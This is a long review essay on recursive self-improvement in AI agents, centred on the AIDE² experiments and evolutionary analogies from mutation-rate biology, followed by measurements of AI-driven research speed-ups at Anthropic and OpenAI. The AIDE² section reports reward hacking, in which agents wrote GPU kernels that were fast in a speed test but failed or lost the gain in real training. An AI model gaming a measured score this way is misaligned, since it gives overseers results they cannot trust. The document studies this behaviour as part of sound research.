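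*RSIFlow* (2026) describes a similar test with five successive improvers, each of which revised the same starting agent. The starting agent scored 48.3 on coding, and the versions revised by the first through fifth improvers scored 48.3, 46.3, 67.9, 67.1 and 68.9. Scores on question answering rose from 44.6 with the first improver to 54.1 with the fifth, and scores on tool use barely changed. On coding, then, the improver got much better once, at the third version, and stayed near that level, as in a system whose rate of improvement rises only once.

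### AIDE²

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), from the company Weco AI, is the most thorough attempt to test whether an improved agent can take over as the improver. It describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code for tasks such as training a model or solving a scheduling-type puzzle. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The system grades each rewritten agent on tasks from three areas, with a fixed spending limit per task, and keeps it only if its grade beats the best so far.

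The agent sees one set of scores while it works, but the grade comes from separate, hidden data. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites had beaten the current best on the visible scores but failed on the hidden ones.

In eight days, the system tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, raising the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. The agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four outside benchmarks that had not been used in the selection.

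| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (optimisation puzzles) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| WeatherBench 2 (forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent matched or beat the human-built one on all four. The improvements were therefore real and fairly general, although the striking weather result comes from one task with three runs per agent. Most of the gains came by step 47, and the second half of the run substantially improved only the ALE-Bench score.

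The final agent chooses among five styles of attempt, such as cautious changes or aggressive rewrites, and no longer always builds on its best solution so far. Every five steps, it tries a different style on the best solution. It also reads a short summary of its earlier work instead of the full record, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter and left more of the budget for further attempts. Some additions had no effect. For example, a rule for avoiding lucky high scores never changed which solution the agent picked in the outside tests.

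Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. The agents wrote small programs for graphics processors, called kernels, and tried to make them fast in an isolated speed test. The researchers then used the kernels to train real models. They counted a case as reward hacking if a kernel was faster in the speed test but lost more than half of that advantage in training, or crashed. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) for the starting agent to 32% (12 of 38) for the final one. The human-built agent's rate was 39%.

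The grade did not directly target this behaviour. But the final agent's instructions include a reminder that hidden data will decide the score and that it should prefer solutions that generalise, which may explain part of the drop. The definition also doesn't require an attempt to cheat, so some cases may have been failed attempts to write a kernel that worked elsewhere.

### The ignition test

The seven accepted rewrites don't show that AIDE² got better at improving itself, because the improved agents didn't write any of them. The human-built agent wrote every rewrite in the main run, using a stronger model than the agents it was rewriting.

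Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran what they call the ignition test, which compared the agent from step 47 with the human-built agent in the role of improver. Each agent was the improver in three runs of 50 steps, and all six runs began by rewriting the step-47 agent. The final grade averaged 0.780 with the step-47 agent as improver and 0.782 with the human-built agent.

The improved agent's runs reached their final level sooner, after about 20 steps on average compared with about 40. This could mean that it was faster at making improvements. But Srikanth and colleagues consider the test inconclusive because each agent had only three runs and the differences between runs were large. The test shows only that the improved agent was not obviously worse.

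The final grades might not have distinguished the two improvers in any case. The main run ended at 0.778, almost the same grade as both sets of test runs. If the difficulty of the tasks or the ability of the fixed model, for example, keeps agents of this kind near 0.78, a good improver and a mediocre one will reach about the same grade and differ only in how fast they reach it.

The test also had no runs driven by the original starting agent, which are needed to tell whether the agent became a better improver than it used to be. It could have become one and still only matched the human-built agent, which was the product of two years' engineering.

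### Noise in two loops

Chance affects an agent's grade in AIDE² in at least two ways. The same agent may find a good solution in one run and miss it in the next, and the score of any one solution can also vary.

When grades contain random error, keeping the agent with the highest grade favours lucky agents. Suppose all 99 rewrites were as good as the original, and each grade had a typical random error of 0.01. The highest grade would still be about 0.025 above the true value. The system would accept that rewrite as an improvement, then reject real improvements of 0.01 or 0.02 because they failed to beat the lucky grade. Since every later rewrite starts from the accepted agent, one mistake can also make the rest of the run worse.

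Comparing two improvers adds another source of noise. A whole run gives only one measurement of the improver that drove it, and that measurement depends partly on lucky and unlucky acceptances. Small differences between improvers are therefore lost in the noise, much as natural selection can't act on advantages below the drift barrier.

Results from other systems suggest that whole runs vary a good deal. *Beneath the Surface* (2026) tested the best agents from 16 evolution runs, each with a different combination of method, harness and benchmark. Over eight attempts at every task, 11 of the agents were more consistent than their starting agents, but three were less consistent and could solve fewer tasks. Each combination had only one run, so it is unclear whether the method or bad luck caused these declines.

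### The spacing of the gains

If improvement were compounding, successful changes should come closer together or get larger. In the main AIDE² run, the system accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The gaps between them were 4, 22, 11, 8, 16 and 22 steps, with no sign of getting shorter. In two further runs of the same kind, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

Luck alone could produce about this many accepted rewrites. If 100 agents had random grades drawn from the same distribution, the second would have a ½ chance of being the best so far, the third a ⅓ chance, and so on. The expected number of new bests is ½ + ⅓ + … + 1/100, or about 4.2, and the three AIDE² runs averaged 4.3. The number of accepted rewrites therefore doesn't show that each improvement made the next one easier to find. The outside benchmarks are much better evidence that the gains were real.

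The main run found four new bests after step 28. If grades were random, new bests would become rarer over time, and about 1.2 would be expected after that step. This hints that improvements accumulated, since later rewrites started from better agents, but the two other runs found fewer new bests overall.

In one ELITE run that Ren and colleagues analysed, most of the improvement came at the start. The system accepted five new agents in ten generations. The first raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60.0% to 81.7%, and the other four together added 5 points. The pattern was different when ELITE started from mini-swe-agent, an established coding agent, with Claude Opus 5.5 as the model. The first accepted change added only 1.6 points, the next two together added 6.7, and the last three added 3.3. Improvement sped up briefly and then slowed, but this was a single run in which each task was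 worth 1.7 points.

### The price of a decisive test

Srikanth and colleagues say that a definite answer would require more runs per improver and then outside tests of every run's final agent, and that the cost would be prohibitive. They give no total, but the number of runs needed per improver is roughly 16 × (typical variation between runs ÷ difference to detect)², for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

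If the final grades of runs with the same improver typically varied by 0.01, detecting a difference of 0.01 between improvers would take 16 runs each, or 32 in total. The main run took eight days for 100 agents, so 32 runs of 50 steps would take about 128 days one at a time, or less in parallel. The spending limits on three of the outside benchmarks add up to $875 per agent, or $28,000 for 32 final agents. Detecting the observed difference of 0.002 would take 400 runs per improver.

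Simpler coding agents would make the test far cheaper. Ren and colleagues report a cost of $30 for a run of the Huxley-Gödel Machine, so 32 runs would cost about $1,000. An original agent and an evolved one could each drive 16 runs from the same starting point, on enough tasks that a single lucky pass would hardly affect the score. A clear win for the evolved agent would show that it had become a better improver. To find out whether the gain compounds, researchers would then have to put its best successor in the same role and see whether the advantage grew.

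## Mutation rates and hypermutable genes in natural populations

Barnett and colleagues evolved a rapidly mutating gene by replacing every lineage that failed to switch. In the wild, nobody replaces the lineages that fail, and most species have very low mutation rates. But certain genes in disease-causing bacteria mutate up to a million times faster than average, and bacteria with broken DNA repair genes are common in the lungs of some patients.

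### The drift barrier

All organisms copy their DNA with fewer than one error per 10 million letters per generation, and some make over 1,000 times fewer errors than that. In *Genetic drift, selection and the evolution of the mutation rate*, Lynch (2016) asks why the less accurate species haven't evolved the same accuracy.

Selection usually pushes mutation rates down, because harmful mutations far outnumber helpful ones. In an asexual population, a variant that improves DNA repair has an advantage equal to the number of harmful mutations it prevents per offspring. Selection can't reliably favour the variant once this advantage falls below the drift barrier, about 1/*N*ₑ, where *N*ₑ is the effective population size, usually at most a tenth of the actual number of individuals.

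Suppose an asexual microbe has an effective population size of one million, and each improvement to its DNA repair removes a tenth of the remaining harmful mutations. When one offspring in 1,000 has a new harmful mutation, the next improvement raises fitness by 0.01%, a hundred times the threshold of one in a million. After 44 improvements, only about one offspring in 100,000 has a new harmful mutation. The 45th improvement would also remove a tenth of these mutations, but it would raise fitness by less than one in a million, so whether it spreads depends on chance.

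Refinement of DNA repair stops sooner in sexual species because recombination quickly separates a repair gene from the mutations it prevents. If a typical harmful mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the same improvements would stop at about one harmful mutation per 2,000 offspring.

Random changes to a repair gene probably damage it more often than they improve it. A population whose mutation rate starts below the barrier should therefore accumulate slight damage to its repair genes until the rate rises again. This is plausible, although Lafond, Saravanakumar and colleagues find little direct evidence of this bias (*Reproductive mode and the evolution of mutation rate*). On Lynch's account, the mutations that evolution depends on are a by-product of imperfect copying.

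### Mutation rates across species

Researchers measure mutation rates in small organisms by repeatedly restarting each line from one individual, so that selection removes very few mutations, and then sequencing the genomes. For larger animals, they compare the genomes of parents and offspring. Lafond and colleagues list rates from 12 mutations per billion DNA letters per generation in humans to 0.0076 per billion in the single-celled *Tetrahymena*, about 1,600 times lower.

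Effective population sizes vary even more. Lewin and Eyre‐Walker (2026) estimated them for 120 species in *A Comparative Analysis of Long‐Term Effective Population Sizes Across Eukaryotes*, with values from 12,500 for the green monkey to 88 million for the single-celled *Paramecium tetraurelia*.

Lynch compared effective population size with the number of mutations per generation in all of a species' protein-coding DNA. Across bacteria, single-celled organisms with a nucleus, and plants and animals, a tenfold larger effective population went with about 5.5 times fewer of these mutations, while the theory predicts ten times fewer. Part of the gap may exist because protein-coding DNA is only a fraction of the DNA under selection in complex organisms.

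This relation is hard to explain if selection tunes mutation rates for evolvability, because the best rate would then have to be up to 1,000 times higher in vertebrates than in most microbes. One model of the rate that maximises long-term adaptation even seems to predict higher rates in larger populations.

The relation between mutation rate and effective population size could be partly circular, as Lynch acknowledges. Researchers usually estimate effective population size by dividing a species' genetic diversity by its mutation rate, so overestimating the mutation rate leads them to underestimate population size. Lynch argues that the errors are too small to matter much, since seven estimates for humans differ by less than a factor of two. The relation also holds for small insertions and deletions, whose rates aren't used to estimate population size.

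Lifespan is a more serious problem, because species with small effective populations also tend to be large-bodied and slow to breed. Lafond and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis by Weinstein and Roy in which generation time influenced both population size and mutation rate, and population size had no independent effect on mutation rate. *Evolution of the highest fidelity DNA replication systems* reports that temperature, body mass, generation time and genome size may together explain over 90% of the variation in mutation rates.

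The relation is also less clear among animals alone. *What sets the mutation rate of a cell type* (de Manuel, Przeworski and colleagues, 2026) found that animals' mutation rates per generation nearly all fall within a tenfold range, though their generation times differ a thousandfold. *Population size interacts with reproductive longevity to shape the germline mutation rate* (Zhu, Beichman and Harris, 2025) estimated that after puberty, the cells that give rise to sperm and eggs gain mutations nearly five times as fast per year in mice as in humans. The simplest version of the drift barrier predicts the opposite, because mice have the larger effective population. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a variant that adds mutations every year does more harm in a species that reproduces late, so selection against it is stronger.

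Comparisons within a species avoid much of this confusion. Budding yeast usually has two copies of its genome and fission yeast usually has one. Lafond and colleagues report that each species has a lower mutation rate in its usual state than in the other, even when the strains have the same genetic background. The drift barrier predicts this, since selection on DNA repair is strongest in the state where cells spend most of their time.

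The same reasoning may explain why nearly all organisms have some error-prone enzymes for copying DNA. Cells use many of these enzymes only under stress, which suggests to some biologists that they evolved to supply mutations in emergencies. Lynch argues instead that they copy so little DNA that selection for accuracy is weak. He points out that enzymes that copy only short stretches during normal cell division are also less accurate than the main ones. Weak selection would explain both cases, though mutations made under stress may still sometimes save a population.

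### Rates far above the barrier

If drift alone stops selection from lowering mutation rates further, the rates should be close to the barrier. Liu and Zhang (2021), in *The rate and molecular spectrum of mutation are selectively maintained in yeast*, estimated the barrier for nine species and found that all nine mutate faster than it predicts. The table shows four of them, with rates in mutations per generation across all the DNA under selection.

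| Species | Estimated barrier | Observed rate | Observed ÷ barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 0.0000004 | 0.00083 | about 2,100 |
| Budding yeast | 0.0000005 | 0.0017 | 3,400 |
| Fruit fly | 0.0015 | 0.19 | about 130 |
| Human | 0.15 | 2.9 | about 19 |

They also tested yeast directly, disabling a repair gene to speed up mutation and then growing 96 lines for about 1,500 generations. They regularly restarted each line from a single cell so that selection had little effect. After restoring the repair gene, they measured the mutation rates of 44 lines. Nineteen mutated significantly faster than their ancestor and 13 significantly slower, and in ten of those 13 the rate had fallen by at least half. Such large reductions should be rare in a species already near its barrier.

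Liu and Zhang conclude that selection keeps yeast's mutation rate from falling as well as from rising. One possible reason is that beneficial mutations favour a higher rate, which would be selection for evolvability. Another is that accurate copying takes too much time or energy. Lynch doubts that this burden is large, because copying the genome generally takes less than 1% of a cell's energy. Lafond and colleagues find good evidence of such a burden only in RNA viruses.

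Lower mutation rates could also come with unrelated disadvantages. Deleting the gene *PSP2* nearly halved yeast's mutation rate, but the gene also helps regulate how cells recycle their components. If most changes to repair genes are damaging, those changes could also keep the mutation rate above a barrier calculated from drift alone. The drift barrier therefore explains why mutation rates differ between microbes and animals better than it explains the rate of any one species. Selection for evolvability may contribute to yeast's rate, but this experiment doesn't isolate its effect.

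### Genes that switch on and off

A contingency locus is a stretch of DNA that mutates much faster than the rest of the genome, usually more than once per 100,000 cell divisions. According to *Selective and non‐selective bottlenecks*, Moxon, Rainey, Nowak and Lenski proposed that bacteria have these loci alongside genes in which mutation is constrained, such as those for basic metabolism.

An average bacterial gene mutates about once per billion divisions, while the fastest contingency loci mutate about once per thousand, as *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis* reports. If a million cells divide, an average gene has a 0.1% chance of producing a mutant, and each of the fastest loci produces about 1,000.

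Many of these loci, like the gene that evolved in Barnett and colleagues' laboratory, contain short DNA repeats that easily gain or lose copies. When the repeat is inside a gene, these changes turn the gene on or off. *Microbial Primer* explains that changes to a repeat in the control region next to a gene can instead adjust how much protein the cell makes.

The affected genes often determine a bacterium's outer surface. *Beyond Junk* gives two examples. In *Neisseria gonorrhoeae*, which causes gonorrhoea, repeats of CTCTT switch a family of surface proteins on and off. In *Haemophilus influenzae*, repeats of CAAT control whether the cell attaches a particular molecule to its outer membrane.

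One well-studied strain of *Campylobacter jejuni*, a common cause of food poisoning, has 29 switching repeats. *Nonselective Bottlenecks Control the Divergence and Diversification of Phase-Variable Bacterial Populations* reports that these repeats mutate at rates from once per 10,000 divisions to once per 250. The repeats influence how the bacteria stick to surfaces and to one another, and how well the bacteria resist viruses and blood serum. If all 29 switched independently, there would be over 500 million possible combinations of settings.

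Repeated immune attacks sustain this switching. When a patient develops antibodies against a surface protein, bacteria with the protein die, while the few that happened to switch it off survive. If their descendants infect someone without those antibodies, the protein may again help them attach to the person's cells, so bacteria that switch it back on do better. The survivors of each round inherit the repeats that made the switch likely. Recombination seldom separates these repeats from the gene they switch because they are part of it.

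Bacteria can also sense changes and adjust their genes in response, but *No Change, No Life* suggests that this may not be enough when attacks are frequent and varied. Random switching ensures that some cells are prepared before an attack begins. It also restores variety after chance events, such as an infection that starts from only a few cells.

A hypermutable gene slows its lineage's growth only slightly because the extra mutations affect only that gene. If the gene switches to a harmful state once per thousand divisions, the lineage loses about 0.1% of its growth per generation. The mutator in Ferrare and Good's example, with 100 times the normal mutation rate across its genome, lost about 4%.

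Repeats can also arise without selection for switching. Lynch accepts that some repeats have produced useful variants, but thinks the vast majority of mutations in them are neutral or harmful. Selection might remove repeats from essential genes and leave them in genes a cell can survive without. This would concentrate them in surface genes even if switching had no benefit.

*Neisseria meningitidis*, which can cause meningitis, illustrates the difficulty. *In-silico prediction and deep-DNA sequencing validation indicate phase variation* identifies 115 genes that probably switch on and off, and reports more DNA repeats than expected in all 20 genomes studied. But two harmless strains had about as many repeats as the others, which casts doubt on the idea that switching evolved to cause disease. This is weaker evidence against the idea that switching evolved to evade immune systems, since harmless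 strains that live in people also encounter them.

The adaptive explanation is most convincing for reversible switches in surface genes under repeated attack, because Barnett and colleagues showed that selection can build such a switch. This doesn't mean that every repeat is an adaptation. In *100+ years of phase variation*, Bayliss, Clark and van der Woude (2025) caution that some researchers use "phase variation", the usual term for this switching, without establishing that the changes are reversible.

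### Mutators in cystic fibrosis

Mutators reach high frequencies in some natural populations of *E. coli*. They are particularly well studied in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* from people with cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease in which bacteria can infect the lungs for years. *The Challenging Life of Mutators* reports that, on average across studies, 27–29% of *P. aeruginosa* samples from these patients are mutators.

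The figure varies widely between studies. *Mucoidy, Quorum Sensing, Mismatch Repair and Antibiotic Resistance in Pseudomonas aeruginosa* reports that 16 of 38 samples (42%) from Argentina were mutators. It counted bacteria as mutators if they became resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin at least eight times as often as a standard strain, a cut-off it calls arbitrary.

The share of mutators also varies between patients. *Coexistence and Within-Host Evolution of Diversified Lineages of Hypermutable Pseudomonas aeruginosa* tested 90 samples from each of two patients and found that 100% and 94% were mutators. At least six months later, the shares were 100% and 90%. In an earlier study of ten patients, the share was no higher than 27% in any patient, so the bacteria can evidently persist without mutators taking over.

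Bacteria in lungs under treatment face antibiotics, an immune response and competing microbes, which gives mutators many chances to hitchhike with beneficial mutations. *From genotype to phenotype* reports that exposure to antibiotics promotes the emergence of mutators, which then acquire resistance more easily. Mutators in these lungs gain a median of 48 mutations per year, compared with an average of 2.6 in other strains.

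Some mutator lineages later decline and disappear, as modifier theory predicts they will once the most valuable mutations have spread. Lafond and colleagues describe an experiment in which two of 12 yeast populations engineered to have high mutation rates went extinct within 2,900 generations. Other mutators evolve lower mutation rates. *Rapid evolution of mutation rate and spectrum* reports that this soon happened even in laboratory populations with a deleted repair system, which lowered their rates by other means.

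A repair gene breaks by accident, and its effect on mutation is a by-product, but the broken gene can still spread through second-order selection. Samples from patients rarely show which mutation a mutator spread with. When 94% of a patient's bacteria are mutators, their higher mutation rate may have helped them outcompete the others, or they may have descended from a cell that was fitter for some other reason. Replaying evolution from frozen samples, as Woods and colleagues did with *E. coli*, could help distinguish these explanations.

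### Evidence about causes

Comparisons between species have a similar weakness, because body size, lifespan and population size vary together. Statistical corrections help only if researchers have measured the right traits and know how those traits affect one another. *The divergence of mean phenotypes under persistent Gaussian selection* shows that differences in effective population size can produce trends across species even when selection is identical. Since larger-bodied species generally have smaller populations, a biologist could mistake such a trend for an adaptation to body size.

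Estimates of population size also cover a limited period, which Lynch puts at roughly the last 2*N*ₑ generations, or about 40,000 for humans if *N*ₑ is 20,000. DNA repair systems are far older. A better test would keep populations of one species at different effective sizes for thousands of generations, then check whether their mutation rates settle at the levels the theory predicts.

### Limits on a selected improver

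In AI development, the amount of testing sets a limit like the drift barrier, as the inconclusive comparison of improvers in AIDE² illustrated. Suppose each refinement to an AI agent removes a tenth of its remaining failures. If the agent fails 10% of its tests, a developer needs about 14,000 tests of each version to detect the refinement reliably. If it fails 1%, the developer needs about 150,000. Developers can pay for more tests, whereas a species can't easily enlarge its population, but the same proportional improvement takes more tests to detect as the failure rate falls.

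A developer who keeps changes without being able to measure their effects may also accumulate slightly harmful ones, as a population below the drift barrier does. The risk is smaller if most of the changes are beneficial, but that also becomes harder to check as the effects shrink.

The natural mechanisms that keep producing useful variation are mostly local and tied to a recurring challenge. Contingency loci, which are hypermutable genes, persist under repeated immune attack because their mutations do little damage elsewhere in the genome. Mutators, which have a raised mutation rate across the whole genome, tend to decline once adaptation slows. If AI improvers follow the same pattern, selection will more readily preserve a specialised routine for a common fault than a setting that makes every change more exploratory. A general mechanism is more likely to persist if it also improves current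 performance, as better folding did for fluorescent proteins.

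## Measurements from companies that use AI to build AI

In most experiments with self-editing agents, the underlying model stayed the same, so nothing the agents discovered went into training a better one. At AI companies, models write code and run experiments for the models that will replace them. If selection can raise a learning system's rate of improvement, the effect should be easiest to find there. But companies change their models, computing power and staff at the same time, so it is hard to isolate the effect of selection. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) adds that outsiders see only what the companies choose to publish, which hides the most advanced work.

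### How much of the work Claude does

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026), Anthropic shared three measurements: how much AI research and development AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led 26% of this research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

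Claude's 26% share of the work doesn't directly measure how much it speeds the work up. If people did as much as before and Claude's 26% came on top, total output would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35 times what people produced alone. The speed-up could be smaller if Claude mostly leads work that nobody would otherwise have bothered to do, or larger if Claude also speeds up the 74% that people lead. The raters may also be biased towards work by models like themselves. A constant bias wouldn't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but a change of rater might.

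Anthropic reports that Claude was writing over 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase by May 2026. In *When AI builds itself*, the company says its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025.

Anthropic's other measurements don't suggest that it develops AI eight times as fast, so the average extra line of code probably contributes far less than the lines engineers used to write. When code takes little effort to produce, people ask for tools and experiments they would once have skipped, and agents may write longer programs than necessary. Other steps also take time, so if coding took half of an engineer's working day and became instant, the engineer could finish at most twice as many projects.

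Code volume may still be somewhat informative. In *Notes*, a collection of short research updates from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Thomas Kwa argues that eight times as much code implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive, under standard economic assumptions. The estimate depends on how much extra code helps. Eight times the code would double a researcher's output if output grew as the cube root of the amount of code, but would raise it by only 41% if output grew as the sixth root.

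Anthropic has also tested Claude's research judgement by comparing its choice of next step with the human researcher's at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (2026) reports that Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. This is a better sign than code volume that AI can improve the process that builds it, because that work depends more on research judgement. However, a good choice at one step doesn't guarantee a good project.

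### Trials with developers

Randomised trials can measure a speed-up directly. In 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work through 246 tasks on their own projects and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. Surveys of staff are therefore poor evidence of how much AI helps.

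That trial used models from early 2025. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) presents newer data in which more recent models do speed developers up, but also warns that the trial method has become unreliable. In any such trial, the developers who benefit most from AI have the most to lose by working without it. If they refuse to take part, or hold back the tasks that suit AI best, the trial will underestimate the speed-up.

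Amy Deng of METR explored an alternative, using 5,305 transcripts of METR's technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code. Transcripts can at best put an upper limit on the time saved, because people also give agents tasks they would never have done themselves.

Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only how fast people write software. AI research also involves waiting for training runs and interpreting their results, so a developer's speed-up doesn't translate directly into an equal speed-up for the company.

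### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

METR also tried to measure the speed of a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It examined internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results on one scale.

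According to the findings summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have advanced since October 2025 at about twice the rate of the previous year and a half (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks that AI probably caused most of this speedup, and saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

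"Most of the acceleration" is a weaker claim than it sounds. If the rate doubled and AI caused just over half of the increase, then without AI progress would still have been almost 1.5 times as fast as before, so AI would have multiplied the rate by only about 1.33. This fits with Anthropic's August risk report, which judged that AI had made the company's research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

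Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR writes that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The timing also makes it unlikely that work led by Claude started the acceleration. The faster trend began in October 2025, and Anthropic estimates that Claude still led under 1% of research and development in February 2026. Claude could, however, have sped up work that people led.

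In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the blogger proposes another cause: training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained this way, and coding agents were too weak then to have been responsible. Anthropic's rate of improvement also roughly doubled in late 2025, which may be the same technique taking effect later. If so, each company's rate rose only once, much like the system in the opening calculation whose gain doubled once and then stayed constant.

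Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also dates the industry's earlier acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models. Progress sped up on three of its four measures. The exception was an index based on a test that allows models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on. A general rise in the ability to improve should probably have sped up progress on that index too.

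The shape of Anthropic's trend is uncertain as well. dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with the Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also fits well. The jump could be a one-off gain from a larger type of model. The steeper slope is the part that could come from AI speeding up research, and it is smaller than the headline figure.

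The Next Web reports that the length of task AI can reliably complete, measured by how long a person would need, is also growing faster, doubling roughly every four months instead of every seven. But long tasks are expensive to build and check, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

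### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require ever harder tasks. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. The loss is also called log-perplexity, because perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss.

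In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record since GPT-3.5. The overfeed.news article *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists several of the values. The last column of the table converts each loss into a typical probability.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
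| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) plots the losses against the models' release dates. OpenAI had measured all 13 models on the same held-out text from its own codebase. The researchers left out OpenAI's newest internal model and fitted two straight lines that meet at a break in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 per year before the break and by 0.156 per year after it, about seven times as fast.

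Standard scaling laws suggest that loss should fall more and more slowly if computing power grows at a steady exponential rate, because each tenfold increase removes a fixed fraction of the loss that can still be removed. If the fraction is a quarter and 0.40 remains, the first tenfold increase removes 0.10 and the next only 0.075. Something else must have changed, such as the training methods, the data or the growth rate of computing power.

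The factor of seven also reflects slow progress in the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Loss had fallen by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, a drop that would take about six months at the 2026 rate. OpenAI therefore had a large improvement, a long plateau and then another run of improvements. The first of the two fitted lines averages the large improvement and the plateau together.

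During the plateau, OpenAI's models improved mainly through reinforcement learning, and loss doesn't capture those gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. The acceleration in 2026 may partly reflect renewed effort on pretraining.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, develops this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. A model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, then combined two years of research, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Once the pretraining problems were solved, the company could also use computing power that had become available in the meantime. On this account, ordinary human research arrived all at once, and loss should fall more slowly when the backlog runs out. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely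 right, only that other explanations have to beat it. The date of the break fits it well.

The measurements could mislead in other ways. OpenAI admits that its set of held-out text is small, and Mowshowitz notes that the figures may not correct for a change in how the company divides text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this could hide progress in the middle of the record and exaggerate the later acceleration. The record also includes only 13 models, which is not many for estimating two slopes and the date of the break between them.

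In December 2026, Anthropic published a loss curve that includes three unreleased models, from August, September and November. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, cautions that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports that the November model had a much lower loss and a clearly higher capability score than Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model. Progress hadn't levelled off by November, but these results don't show what drove it.

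### Compounding or larger inputs

None of these companies held its outside inputs fixed, so their faster progress isn't by itself evidence of compounding. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies (excluding Google's Gemini) grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. More revenue pays for more chips, researchers and data. Part of that revenue comes from earlier improvements, so the growth of the whole business may lead to further growth even if AI contributes nothing to research.

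The public figures on computing power are incomplete. 机器之心 reports that, according to Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, most Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, often much less. Anthropic evidently didn't need enormous training runs to make progress. However, the statement doesn't cover the experiments that preceded those runs and gives no comparable total for earlier years.

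Better data can contribute more than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on every combination of training recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7. Their largest models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of McCandlish's figure, so the balance could differ at full scale. To credit AI with gains from data, we would need to know whether AI filtered or wrote the data or the company bought it.

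Even complete records of inputs wouldn't settle the question unless we also knew how strongly each input affects progress. Suppose a company's progress doubles while its research computing power triples. If progress grows as the square root of computing power, the extra chips account for a factor of 1.73, which leaves a factor of 1.15 for AI, staff and data together. If it grows as the cube root, a factor of 1.39 is left. Outsiders don't know how much computing power the company spends on research or how progress depends on it.

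Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. He thinks the first stage is much stronger than he used to believe. He is less sure about the second, because experiments need computing power as well as labour. He thinks a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strongest claims about bottlenecks, but that shortages of computing power could still slow progress later.

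But Davidson asks whether the loop would accelerate with computing power held fixed. Anthropic's computing power was presumably growing during the period METR studied, which would make a shortage hard to see.

A company could get better evidence by assigning research teams at random to its newest model or the previous one for several months, with equal staff, data and computing power. The difference in what the two groups achieved would measure how much the new model speeds up research. If improvement compounds, the speed-up should be larger when the company repeats the comparison with its next model. Companies may be reluctant to do this because half of their teams would have to use a worse model.

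### A company as a selection process

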